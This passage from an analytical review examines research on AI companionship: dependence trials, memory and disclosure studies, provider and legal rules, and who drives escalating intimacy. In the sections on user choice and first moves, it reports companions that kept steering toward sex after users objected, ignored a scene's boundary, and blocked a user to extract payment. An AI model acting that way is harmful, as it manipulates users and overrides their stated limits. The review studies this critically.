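They report a value of 20, meaning one additional person shows the pattern for every 20 who use a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding AI. Working back from the published odds ratio of 1.32 gives rates of about 26 percent with relationship-seeking AI and 21 percent with relationship-avoiding AI, and 1 / (0.26 − 0.21) is 20. If 20 people used a relationship-seeking AI for a month, about five would show the pattern, but about four of those five would have shown it with a relationship-avoiding AI too. So most of the 23.4 percent can't be attributed to the AI seeking a relationship.

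For emotional rather than political topics, the number was 28. That result came from a one-sided test (p = .037) and would have missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The number fell to 12 when a relationship-seeking AI discussing emotional topics was compared with a relationship-avoiding AI discussing politics. This is the strongest of the three results and probably the closest to how people use companion apps.

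However, calling the outcome "harm" is a stretch. The profiles depend only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by half a point counts the same as someone who came to detest the conversations. Random variation would put some people in every profile even if nobody's feelings had changed. When the researchers compared the size of the trends instead, the gap between wanting and liking was still larger in the companionship conditions (by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations). This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the problem that people answered the final questionnaire while reacting to a permanent ending. Repeating the analysis with only the first three weeks would be a fair check.

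A deeper problem is that sadness when something ends is different from wanting it, which in addiction research means feeling a pull to seek it out. Intentions to seek AI companionship in future are closer to that meaning, and they rose with relationship-seeking AI. But people never act on many of the intentions they state in questionnaires.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 earlier studies of chatbots and robots. The reviewers found that none of the studies established true attachment or a behavioural addiction. By their criteria, use becomes a problem when people lose control over it, let it crowd out the rest of their lives or carry on despite conflict and harm. Kirk's participants could hardly meet the first criterion, since the experimenters controlled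 how much each participant used the AI.

The researchers point out two differences from addiction. A stronger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, but the strongest dose of relationship-seeking weakened attachment. Severe addiction also damages people's health or livelihood, whereas a month with this AI mostly neither helped nor harmed them. The researchers think heavy use is more likely to do harm by displacing healthier activities. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, as ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time with other people. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), the published summary of a talk by a researcher at the institute, nonetheless refers to "addiction-like patterns", which is a stronger claim than the trial can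 support.

Human relationships also lose their early excitement as the bond deepens, and people don't usually call that dependence. Kirk and colleagues answer that people in a healthy relationship get something in return, whereas their participants felt less understood over time. This is a good reason to doubt that the trial captured a maturing friendship, but it doesn't establish dependence, since many people keep watching a television series they no longer enjoy and are still sorry when it ends. Evidence of dependence would be that people who are free to leave try to cut down and fail, or keep talking to the AI at the expense of sleep, work or friends.

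## What does remembering past conversations change?

When Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants an AI with memory, few of the outcomes they measured changed. In the most detailed study of people talking to an AI with memory, however, students who felt remembered in one conversation tended to feel more comfortable confiding in the next. The two results are compatible, mainly because whether a system has a memory does not determine whether its user feels remembered.

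### Ten days with an agent that remembers

In a ten-day study by Sumida and colleagues, 24 students talked to the voice agent InteLLA, which opened every session after the first by referring to the previous one. The prompt for these openings described the model as "reconnecting with a friend", so InteLLA was set up to treat the students as friends from the second day.

After each session, students rated five things on seven-point scales: familiarity, comfort in disclosing, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment. To find out which of them grew, the researchers fitted a growth model to each one in turn:

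w(t) = α + β × s(t) + ε(t)

Here w(t) is a student's rating in session t, and α is that student's baseline, which keeps students who rate everything highly from distorting the trend. The term s(t) is the session number minus the average session number (about 5.3), β is the average change per session, and ε(t) is the variation the trend doesn't explain.

Only comfort in disclosing grew reliably, by 0.081 points per session, or about 0.7 points between the first session and the tenth. Enjoyment rose by 0.057 points per session, which could be chance (p = .069). Perceived memory stayed flat (0.001 points per session) even though InteLLA had more to remember every day, so the students evidently weren't rating how much it had stored.

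Nobody in this study talked to a version of InteLLA without memory, so memory may not be the reason that comfort grew. Akbulut and colleagues did include a group without memory when they had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. People whose chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next still rated their conversations 0.11 points deeper and felt 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session. The students may have become more comfortable with InteLLA simply by getting used to it.

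### Does feeling remembered today predict opening up tomorrow?

A cross-lagged model tests whether one rating predicts a different rating in the next session:

w(t+1) = α + b × x(t) + ρ × w(t) + γ × s(t) + ε(t)

If w is comfort in disclosing and x is perceived memory, b shows whether students who feel more remembered than usual one day feel more comfortable the next. The term ρ × w(t) accounts for the fact that someone who is comfortable one day will probably be comfortable the next day anyway. The term γ × s(t) removes any steady trend over the ten days, and α and ε(t) have the same roles as before.

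Sumida and colleagues ran this model for all 20 ordered pairs of ratings and found five significant links:

| Rating today | Rating in the next session | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived memory | Comfort in disclosing | 0.165 | .001 |
| Enjoyment | Comfort in disclosing | 0.280 | .022 |
| Enjoyment | Perceived memory | 0.343 | < .001 |
| Familiarity | Perceived memory | 0.290 | .005 |
| Comfort in disclosing | Perceived memory | 0.268 | .033 |

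Twenty tests will produce about one false positive on average, so the weaker links deserve some doubt. Only the links from perceived memory to comfort and from enjoyment to perceived memory would remain significant under a strict correction for 20 tests.

Three of the five links lead to perceived memory. Students felt more remembered after sessions they had enjoyed or felt at ease in, although the same software handled memory throughout. Sumida and colleagues therefore call perceived memory a "relational appraisal", meaning that it partly reflects how the relationship is going. Conversational quality had the strongest link with enjoyment in the same session (0.430) but did not reliably predict any other rating in the next one.

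The researchers also tested whether perceived memory leads to later enjoyment through disclosure. They estimated this indirect effect at 0.082 (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.155) by multiplying the link from perceived memory to next-session comfort (0.165) by the link from comfort to enjoyment in that same session (0.497). The remaining direct link was close to zero (0.005), so they conclude that disclosure fully accounts for the connection.

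The data don't fully support that conclusion. Students rated comfort and enjoyment on the same questionnaire, so they may have felt comfortable because they were having fun. When the researchers added conversational quality as a second possible route, the interval for disclosure was 0.011 to 0.089 and the interval for quality was −0.033 to 0.127. The midpoints are almost identical, so quality could matter as much as disclosure, even though the study measured its role less precisely.

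The link from perceived memory to later comfort has a similar problem. The baseline α removes lasting differences between students but not differences between one student's good and bad days. Each cross-lagged model also included only one other rating, so the model for perceived memory and comfort left out enjoyment. An enjoyable session could make a student feel remembered today and comfortable tomorrow, even if feeling remembered had no effect on comfort.

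### Why giving an AI memory changed so little

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot with or without memory. Those with the memory version rated it 0.67 standard deviations higher for knowing about them and tailoring its replies, but they did not grow closer to it any faster or report disclosing more.

The effect may have been too small to detect. If feeling remembered increases comfort by as much as the students' ratings suggest, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations should increase disclosure by about 0.11 (0.67 × 0.165). The experiment was large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.30, so it could easily have missed one of 0.11.

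The trial by Kirk and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Memory raised participants' ratings of being remembered by about 50 points out of 100, equivalent to three points on a seven-point scale. Multiplying that by 0.165 gives an expected rise in comfort of half a point, or about 8 points out of 100. Such a rise would have been conspicuous in a trial where the AI's warmth changed comfort by only 2.5 points, yet the researchers describe the effects of memory as muted.

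A likely explanation is that the students' perceived memory scores also measured how understood they felt, since half of each score came from the statement that InteLLA "understands me". Sumida and colleagues could check this by repeating their analysis with only the question about remembering past conversations. If the link to later comfort disappeared, feeling understood would be the better explanation.

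The two randomised experiments also compared an AI that had memory with one that didn't, while Sumida and colleagues compared people's better and worse days using an AI that always had it. Memory lapses may matter more when people expect to be remembered. One student said that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and repeated its questions, after which they treated it "more as speaking practice" than as a relationship. Nobody has directly tested whether lapses do more harm than successful recall does good, but if they do, memory could matter a lot from day to day and still make little difference on average.

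Since people also mistake warmth for memory, a rise in perceived memory after an update may mean only that the assistant has become friendlier.

Memory may still affect what people type. When Akbulut and colleagues used software to count disclosures in the transcripts, the count rose by 0.156 per session without memory and by 0.096 more than that with it (p = .011). By the fifth day, that adds up to about 0.4 extra disclosures. The result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, and the difference in average counts (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) narrowly missed significance. A real effect is plausible, though, because an assistant that asks about someone's sister by name will often get an answer about her. The user might not regard that answer as opening up, which would explain why the questionnaires showed no difference.

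The "memory" condition also included instructions on how to personalise replies. On the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, people in this condition were already 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow its advice than people in the control group. The researchers suspect that the instructions caused this difference. The instructions could also have affected later outcomes, including the number of disclosures.

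Earlier work gave more reason to expect memory to affect disclosure. In 2024, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues studied CareCall, a chatbot for public health check-ins. Quan and colleagues summarise the study as finding that long-term memory supported familiarity and greater disclosure about health. Memory has an obvious use in a check-in, where a chatbot can ask about last week's bad knee. Its use is less obvious in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, who assigned a new topic every day.

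### Sudden falls and rises

Relationships can also change abruptly. Sumida and colleagues defined a crash as a change between consecutive sessions more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge as a change more than one standard deviation above. Across 202 pairs of consecutive sessions, comfort in disclosing crashed 18 times and surged 32 times.

The researchers then tried to predict these events from 351 features of the students' words, voices and faces, including how much their expressed vulnerability varied and how often they made small listening noises. To detect a change, the model could use data from every session up to and including the one in which the change occurred, but to forecast it, the model could use only the earlier sessions. They always tested the model on a student whose data had not been used to train it.

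They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is how often a model is right when it predicts the event, and the score averages precision across stricter and looser thresholds for making that prediction. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about the event's frequency, so the scores below need comparing with the frequencies beside them.

| Rating | Crash frequency | Crash detected | Crash forecast | Surge frequency | Surge detected | Surge forecast |
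|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | .173 | .154 | .237 | .168 | .219 | .159 |
| Comfort in disclosing | .089 | .073 | .196 | .158 | .197 | .165 |
| Perceived memory | .119 | .126 | .119 | .144 | .200 | .169 |
| Conversational quality | .168 | .204 | .145 | .228 | .300 | .249 |
| Enjoyment | .104 | .136 | .116 | .139 | .185 | .171 |

Most scores are only slightly better than guessing, and a few are worse. Sumida and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept, but they conclude that surges are easier to detect than crashes. Averaged over the five ratings, detection scores were .082 higher for surges than for crashes, but random guessing would have produced .037 of that difference because surges are more common.

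The forecast of crashes in comfort did best relative to guessing, scoring .196 against a crash frequency of .089. The researchers suggest that some crashes build up slowly, as a student drifts away from their usual behaviour. But the detection model had the same earlier sessions, plus the session of the crash itself, and it scored below chance. With 351 features and only 18 crashes, luck explains the forecast's score at least as well as drift does.

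Surges in enjoyment also seemed to last. Enjoyment stayed up after 21 of 28 surges, but recovered after only 11 of 21 crashes. This difference was highly significant in the researchers' permutation test (p < .001), though an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about .1. Providers could not yet rely on these findings to predict when a particular user is about to pull back.

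### When should an AI bring up what it remembers?

How an AI refers to past conversations can matter, as well as whether it does. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a scripted chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing their teeth. The chatbot quoted what they had said the week before, paraphrased it or didn't refer to it specifically. People found it more engaging and intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased them, but they wrote no more and were no keener to continue using it.

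Quoting also made people more worried that the chatbot was collecting too much information about them. This was the only clear difference across six privacy questions, and average concern was low in every group. However, flossing is not a sensitive subject, and people might react more strongly to seeing a confession quoted word for word.

The eight users Guo and colleagues interviewed about memory objected mostly to companions bringing up memories at the wrong time. One was role-playing a life-or-death conflict when the companion interrupted to soothe a fear of thunder it remembered. Another asked for something iced and got a reminder to avoid cold drinks. But users also complained when a companion ignored things they had deliberately told it, so a companion can't avoid complaints just by never mentioning the past.

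Guo and colleagues based a prompt called Reconsider on these complaints. Before using a stored detail, the model has to check whether it is still true, whether it is about the right person, and whether the user permits this use. It also has to check whether the reply would be worse without the detail, why now is the right moment to use it, and how much it can infer from the detail. The model can then drop the detail, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first.

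In one test, a user who had been anxious about an exam said it had gone well and asked for a relaxing way to celebrate. With ordinary instructions, a model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them up again. With the Reconsider prompt, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. The prompt can also make a model too cautious. When a user said that "that thing" was keeping them awake, a model following Reconsider asked what they meant, although it had information about two likely causes and could have offered both.

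Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies from five models. They preferred replies written with the Reconsider prompt to those written with the ordinary instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but agreed with each other on only 220 pairs. Much of the advantage may come from the prompt's general advice on conversation. In a smaller test with two of the models, Guo and colleagues compared the full prompt with a version that left out only the parts about memory. The full prompt won by 6 to 8 points, whereas it had beaten the ordinary instructions by about 20 points with the same two models. No users took part in these comparisons, so whether people would prefer the replies is unknown.

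An AI can also fail by not following up. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated 60 sessions between a user and an assistant with memory, and in most runs inserted a mental health crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than in matched conversations without one, largely because it recommended next steps too early. It did this most often when the user's recovery had stalled. It also often left out support clinicians would expect, such as checking in later or planning what to do next.

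The study's 14,256 simulations vary in tone, health knowledge and type of crisis, but all are based on the chat histories of 22 people. In each one, a language model played the user. The results are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they happen to real users.

### Counting forgetting, errors and deletions

Perceived memory is a feeling, but memory failures are events with dates. An evaluator with access to transcripts and memory records could look for several kinds:

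| Event | Sign in the records | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The assistant asks for something the user has already told it | The user may have wanted it to forget |
| False memory | The user corrects a detail | Many users let mistakes pass |
| Outdated memory | The assistant mentions a problem that is over | The records may not show when it ended |
| Unwelcome reminder | The user objects or changes the subject | People also change the subject for other reasons |
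| Deletion | The user removes a stored item or conversation | The user may be protecting privacy or just tidying up |

Estimates of how often memory fails depend heavily on how researchers count. Quan and colleagues asked users of the emotional support agent PAIR for a correction whenever they gave it a low rating for understanding. Eight corrections in 1,093 sessions concerned memory, or about one per user every 33 days. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees reported a bad experience with memory "every three or four days". That person may have been unlucky, but PAIR's users may also have noticed many errors without rating the session low enough to be asked for a correction. Some PAIR users also complained that it forgot their corrections, which would appear in a count of corrections as two unrelated errors at most.

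To measure how a memory failure affects a relationship, a researcher could compare the same user's disclosures in the sessions just before and just after it. Comparing users with each other would be misleading because people who confide more give the system more to forget. The jasmine user, for example, would be likely to experience more failures than someone who only asks for recipes. If her assistant asked her one morning whether she had any siblings, the researcher could look for a drop in the depth of her messages that week.

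Deletion is harder to interpret, since people can't make a friend forget. Participants in the interview study *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) deleted particular conversations to shape what their AI companion "knew" about them. Someone who does this may be withdrawing from the relationship, or may care enough about it to manage what the companion remembers. The user's later behavior helps distinguish the two. A user who deletes a conversation about her sister and never mentions her sister again probably doesn't want to discuss the subject further, while one who retells the story the following week in different words may only have wanted to replace the earlier version.

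## What counts as exceeding the system's role, and who is driving?

Over forty sessions, a user's conversations with an assistant that remembers her can move from drying flowers to a family quarrel. Whether the assistant has then exceeded its role depends on who defines the role, since providers, lawmakers and users define it differently. Whether the assistant caused the change is a separate question. It can overstep by declaring love once, with no effect on the user, or draw her into increasingly personal conversation through replies that nobody would object to individually.

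### The provider's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. A section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", forbids the assistant from engaging a user in any relationship that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones. The assistant also may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness" by initiating undue familiarity or flirtation.

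In the sample replies, an acceptable response to a user who writes that he is a little lonely tonight offers sympathy and asks what would help. It is unacceptable for the assistant to say that it wishes it could be there to hold him and that he is special. When another user admits to romantic feelings, the assistant may treat them as fine, provided they don't harm her relationships or make her withdraw from what matters to her, but it may not say that it feels a special connection too.

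OpenAI therefore lets users feel close to the assistant but restricts what the assistant contributes. In the romantic example, the user expresses feelings first, so an assistant can break the rules by reciprocating feelings as well as by initiating them. But the word "undue" leaves a lot to judgement. Each sample also covers only a single exchange, and escalation over forty sessions is harder to assess because each step may look small compared with the last.

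OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* place the section at "root" level, so neither developers nor users can override it. The notes for August 2026 announce clearer rules on relationships with teenagers but mention no change to the rule for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), with users under 18 ChatGPT should avoid talking romantically, fostering reliance on it for emotional support or suggesting that it feels anything. The company applies these limits to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whose age its software estimates to be under 18. An affectionate reply may therefore be acceptable for one user and not for another, so an evaluator has to know which version of ChatGPT the user had.

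OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is partly a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how the models behave. The Spec covers the model but not the whole product, which includes features such as memory, and this leaves a gap for anyone studying long relationships. If the software retrieves a user's mention of a funeral every morning, the model may follow every rule while the product keeps returning her to her most painful subject.

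Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), puts more weight on what the user would want. Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and acknowledges, as OpenAI does, that its models may not always live up to the document.

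These two standards require different evidence. To apply OpenAI's rule on flirtation, an evaluator can search the transcripts for the assistant's first flirtatious message. To apply Anthropic's test, she has to ask the user, and after forty sessions the conversations may have influenced the user's reflection. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This is also hard to assess, because transcripts seldom show whether a user has stopped seeing friends.

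### What the law covers

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts systems that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that remembers a user's quarrel and asks about it arguably meets the definition, even if its provider offers it as a tool. The exemption is hard to claim once people also confide in the assistant.

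The duties that follow mostly concern disclosure and safety. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users to take breaks if they know those users are minors. These duties do not prohibit a companion from proposing marriage to an adult, so a system can comply with the law while breaking its own provider's rules.

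China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or create dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The rule against obstruction is much easier to check, because outsiders can tell a companion they are leaving and see what it replies, but they can rarely establish a company's design goals.

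### What the user came for

A user's own purpose is the most personal standard but also the least stable. The jasmine user asked only for drying instructions, but by session forty she may well want the assistant to ask about her sister. Holding the assistant to her first request would make every friendship that grows out of practical help a violation, but if the evaluator goes by what she wants now, an assistant could escape criticism by changing what she wants.

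A reasonable compromise is to look at the moments when the purpose changed. The user might have brought up her sister herself and welcomed the follow-up questions, or she might have answered them briefly and returned to the tea. Her purpose clearly widened in the first case but not the second, even if the two sets of transcripts have the same average depth.

The table shows how OpenAI's rule for adults, Anthropic's test and the user's purpose would probably apply to four invented events.

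| Event | Rule against initiating closeness | Reliance the user would endorse | The user's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for flirtation and gets it | Acceptable, unless it undermines her human relationships | Acceptable if she would endorse it later | Acceptable |
| A user who came for tea advice mentions being lonely, and the assistant replies that it longs to hold her | Violation | Unclear from one reply | Violation |
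| A user asks her romantic companion to stop talking about sex, and it continues | Violation | Probably a violation | Violation |
| An assistant asks about the user's sister before she has mentioned her that day | Depends on what counts as "undue" | Acceptable if she values being asked | Depends on whether she still comes only for tea advice |

The standards agree most easily when a user has objected. They help least when the assistant asks, unprompted, about the sister, which is also the event that persistent memory makes most likely.

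### The argument from user choice

Some adults want intimacy with an AI, and it is fair to ask why a provider should stop them, since people are free to enter one-sided or unwise relationships with each other. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese social media platform to recruit and interview 30 people who were in intimate relationships with AI. Most were young women, many had configured their partner's personality themselves, and ten also had a human partner. One feared losing her AI partner to the provider's rules, which she called "the edicts of the platform".

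Pang and colleagues criticise research that treats such bonds mainly as compensation for loneliness. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), the psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska also warns against pathologising these bonds. She argues that insulting someone for using an AI companion could do more psychological damage than the companion. The providers accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI aims to restrict intellectual freedom only where it thinks it must, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them.

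This is a good argument against banning intimacy but a much weaker defence of a system that escalates on its own, since someone who can choose a relationship can also choose its limits. One woman interviewed for Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she disliked how it steered their conversations towards sex, and it replied that their relationship had already reached that stage. Another told hers to stop doing this, and it apologised and then did it again. Both women had chosen a romance with an AI, but respecting their choices would also have meant stopping when they objected.

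Continued use is also an imperfect sign of choice. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a second analysis of the same interviews, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report that seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companion and five of those seven went back. Some may have returned because they valued the relationship. But one participant compared her difficulty staying away to taking drugs, and another said he hated hiding his use from friends and couldn't stop. The first kind of return might pass Anthropic's test and the second might fail it, though both would look the same in an app's usage figures.

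The hardest case is a user who asks her AI companion to surprise her and take the lead. She has agreed in advance to let it take the initiative, but not to everything it might do. She can't waive OpenAI's root-level ban on proactive flirtation, though the wording leaves open whether flirtation she has invited is proactive. The most workable reading is probably that her invitation counts until she objects.

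### When the companion makes the first move

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. One of these romances began after the assistant wrote an essay on a topic it had been discussing with the participant, who used Claude and Gemini. The essay ended with thanks to "my human partner". She asked what that meant, and when it answered, "Well, would you be willing?", she agreed.

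In an acknowledgement, "partner" usually means a collaborator. The assistant may have written a conventional line of thanks, which the user then asked about, and its reply turned an ambiguous word into a proposal. If so, the assistant raised the status of the relationship, but her question gave it the opportunity. What they had said beforehand might change this interpretation.

Other participants described more obvious advances. A Character.ai companion took its user to an imaginary playground and told her that it wanted to spend the rest of its time with her. A man who used ChatGPT said that his companion sometimes flirted before their relationship became romantic. In one scene, he had put himself and the companion in separate bedrooms, but it came and got into his bed. He partly shaped the scene by choosing the sleeping arrangements, but the separate bedrooms also set a boundary, which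 the companion ignored.

Chen and Hiniker also found many cases of users escalating. One man opened conversations by announcing that they were going to be intimate, and the chatbot agreed. Another would briefly describe his day and then ask to talk about sex. The woman whose companion kept returning to sex had chosen to tell it that she was pregnant, and they then role-played antenatal appointments. She led the family story and it led the sexual talk, so neither drove the whole relationship. An evaluator should therefore record separately who leads in affection, sexual content, private disclosure and declared status.

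### A romance that "just kind of happened"

Tait describes Vera, a 44-year-old married woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small tasks, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude personable. In November 2025 she and the chatbot, by then a customised character called Theodore, said they loved each other. She says she had not been looking for an AI companion and "it just kind of happened."

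Vera can hardly be mistaken about having started with dog food, so her account is good evidence that a romance can grow out of ordinary use, though poor evidence of how that happens. The two confessed their love "for each other", which leaves open who confessed first, and someone had to customise Theodore at some point. The story could have come from either a chatbot that slowly became more affectionate or a lonely user who slowly asked for more.

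Asking the chatbot doesn't help show who is driving. Vera pasted Tait's questions into the chat, and the replies described how much her self-esteem had improved since the two "met". By then, the model's context window presumably included its role as a devoted boyfriend called Theodore, but it may not have included the early conversations.

### What recollection can prove

Users remember most reliably whether something striking happened and how they felt about it. A person is unlikely to invent a chatbot's declaration of love, and 13 of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants also shared parts of their chat history. Evaluators can also use such accounts to decide which behaviours to look for.

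Memory is much less reliable about the order of small events. People remember a proposal better than the compliments before it, some of which may have been their own. Shame could distort their accounts further. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that they hid the relationship or felt embarrassed by it, and accepting an advance is less embarrassing than making one. Someone who is proud of the relationship might remember it as mutual from the start.

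Excerpts that users select have some of the same weaknesses. The researchers asked for key moments, such as when the relationship began, so they received more turning points than ordinary conversations. A screenshot of a chatbot's declaration shows that it made one, but the user may have invited it in an earlier message that the screenshot leaves out.

Neither interview study can show how often companions escalate. Chen and Hiniker recruited people who had already had a romance with an AI, and Pang and colleagues recruited only people whose relationship was ongoing. If an assistant made an ambiguous advance to a thousand users and 990 ignored it, the ten who responded might well appear in a study of AI romance, while the others would have no romance to report. If the assistant never made an advance and ten users pursued it, the same study might interview ten people in similar relationships.

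Users' accounts also can't establish that a company meant its system to drive a relationship, even when the system does. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, and companies do have a commercial motive. One participant's companion blocked her after arguments, and she used up her free messages winning it back and had to pay for more. But a model can also behave in ways its developer didn't plan. Joanne Jang of OpenAI writes in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the behaviour of its models reflects explicit design decisions and how these generalise, sometimes in unintended ways.

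### A worked example of who leads

Complete transcripts solve the problem of memory, so it is tempting to think that they would also reveal who is driving. Imagine that an evaluator has every message from seven sessions and grades each one for depth, from D1 for public facts to D4 for emotional vulnerability, leaving out filler. The system has no private life to disclose, so its grades show how intimate its messages would be if a person had written them. These are the invented averages:

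| Session | User | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the average rise per session:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(d − mean d) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Here t is the session number and d is the depth. Over the first six sessions, the slope is 7.35 / 17.5 = 0.42 for the user and 7.90 / 17.5 = 0.45 for the system. Both escalated at almost the same rate, but the difference of 0.03 doesn't show who led, because one can stay ahead of the other while both escalate at the same rate.

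The timing looks more revealing. The user's depth in each session is close to the system's depth in the session before:

| System's depth | User's depth in the next session | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (session 1) | 1.2 (session 2) | 0.2 |
| 1.6 (session 2) | 1.5 (session 3) | 0.1 |
| 2.1 (session 3) | 2.0 (session 4) | 0.1 |
| 2.7 (session 4) | 2.6 (session 5) | 0.1 |
| 3.0 (session 5) | 3.0 (session 6) | 0.0 |

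The gap between the system's depth in one session and the user's depth in the next is never more than 0.2 and averages 0.1. The gap between the user's depth in one session and the system's in the next averages 0.86. It seems that the system goes deeper first and the user catches up one session later.

Much of this pattern would appear in any two rising series if one were higher than the other. A fairer check is whether unusually large steps by the system tend to come before unusually large steps by the user. They hardly do here, since the correlation between the system's steps and the user's next steps is only .18. With four pairs of steps, even a much higher correlation could be due to chance. Grading errors add to the uncertainty. If a session has 25 graded messages and their depths typically vary by about one level, its average has a standard error of 0.2, as large as the biggest gap in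 the table.

The grades also do not capture one of the system's strongest ways of leading, which is asking questions. "What did your sister say at the funeral?" counts as filler because it discloses nothing about the system, but it invites an answer at D4. An evaluator should therefore also grade the depth of the answer that each question invites, and note who first raised each subject.

In session 7 the user pulls back, asking how long dried jasmine keeps and mentioning the weather, and her average falls to 1.4. The system stays at 3.2, perhaps by telling her how much it has missed their talks. Over all seven sessions, the user's slope drops to 0.21 and the system's only to 0.38.

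This session is the best evidence in the example that the system has exceeded its role. The system keeps pressing for closeness after the user has returned to the subject of tea, which conflicts with her purpose that day and probably with OpenAI's rule. That would be true even if she had led every earlier session.

Session 7 is ambiguous evidence of who was driving. It shows that the system doesn't simply match the depth of the user's latest messages. But the system's memory contains six increasingly intimate sessions, so it may still be following the user as she was last week. The session also breaks the earlier pattern, in which the user caught up with the system's previous depth. Had she done so again, she would have reached 3.2, but she fell 1.8 short, so she was able to ignore whatever influence the system had.

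### Why going first doesn't prove driving

The system may go first because it anticipates the user, so going first doesn't show that it caused what followed. Language models learn from human conversation, in which someone who mentions a funeral and then a sister often goes on to mention a quarrel. If the system raises the quarrel on Monday and the user would have raised it on Tuesday anyway, the topic has come up a day earlier, but the relationship has hardly changed.

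A shared cause may also deepen both sides of the conversation. Suppose the anniversary of the user's father's death is approaching. She becomes more emotional as the date gets closer, and the system, which has the date in memory, brings him up more often. Neither would be influencing the other. If the user instead asked for a warmer companion after session 1 because she already wanted to confide in it, the system's depth would rise first, but on her instructions. The people Pang and colleagues interviewed shaped their partners in such ways, so an evaluator needs the settings and custom instructions as well as the messages.

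More sessions would make the pattern clearer but wouldn't rule out these explanations. An evaluator can statistically control for an anniversary they know about, but not for a worry the user hasn't mentioned to anyone.

An evaluator can find out whether the system is driving the user's disclosures by varying its behaviour. In sessions chosen at random, the software holds the system's own disclosures at D1 while keeping its questions and responsiveness the same. Because the choice is random, the user's private worries can't affect which sessions are restricted. If she tends to disclose less in the session after a restricted one, the system's disclosures were leading her to disclose more. If her disclosures deepen just as quickly, something else is responsible, such as her own wishes or the system's questions, and the evaluator could vary the questions next.

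The rise can have more than one driver. If users' depth rises by 0.42 levels per session with the ordinary system and by 0.30 with the restricted one, the system's disclosures account for 0.12 levels of the rise, or a little over a quarter. The closest experiment so far is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it varied the system's whole manner between people, not only its disclosures. In that trial, the topic of conversation affected people's comfort in sharing personal thoughts more than the AI's manner did.

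## Can the model be tested without human participants?

Experiments that vary an assistant's behaviour with real users can take weeks, and the provider may replace the model before they end. It is much quicker to send a model prepared messages, or to have another language model play the user, and then score the replies. Such tests can show how a model behaves and what changes its behaviour, but not whether anyone would grow attached to it.

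### Counting signs of companionship

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a test from what people write about their relationships with chatbots. They searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts containing the word "companion" and chose 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed behaviours such as giving the AI a name, preferring it to people or coming to see it as more than a tool. Three language models then wrote messages that a user showing each behaviour might send. The test has 368 messages covering 31 behaviours.

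The tested model replies once to each message, and another model, Qwen-3, rates the reply. Four traits count as reinforcing companionship: agreeing too readily, sounding human, trying to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. Four others count as keeping boundaries: directing the user to other people, deferring to professionals, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining to be treated as a person. A reply that shows none of these traits, such as one that only answers a question, is neutral.

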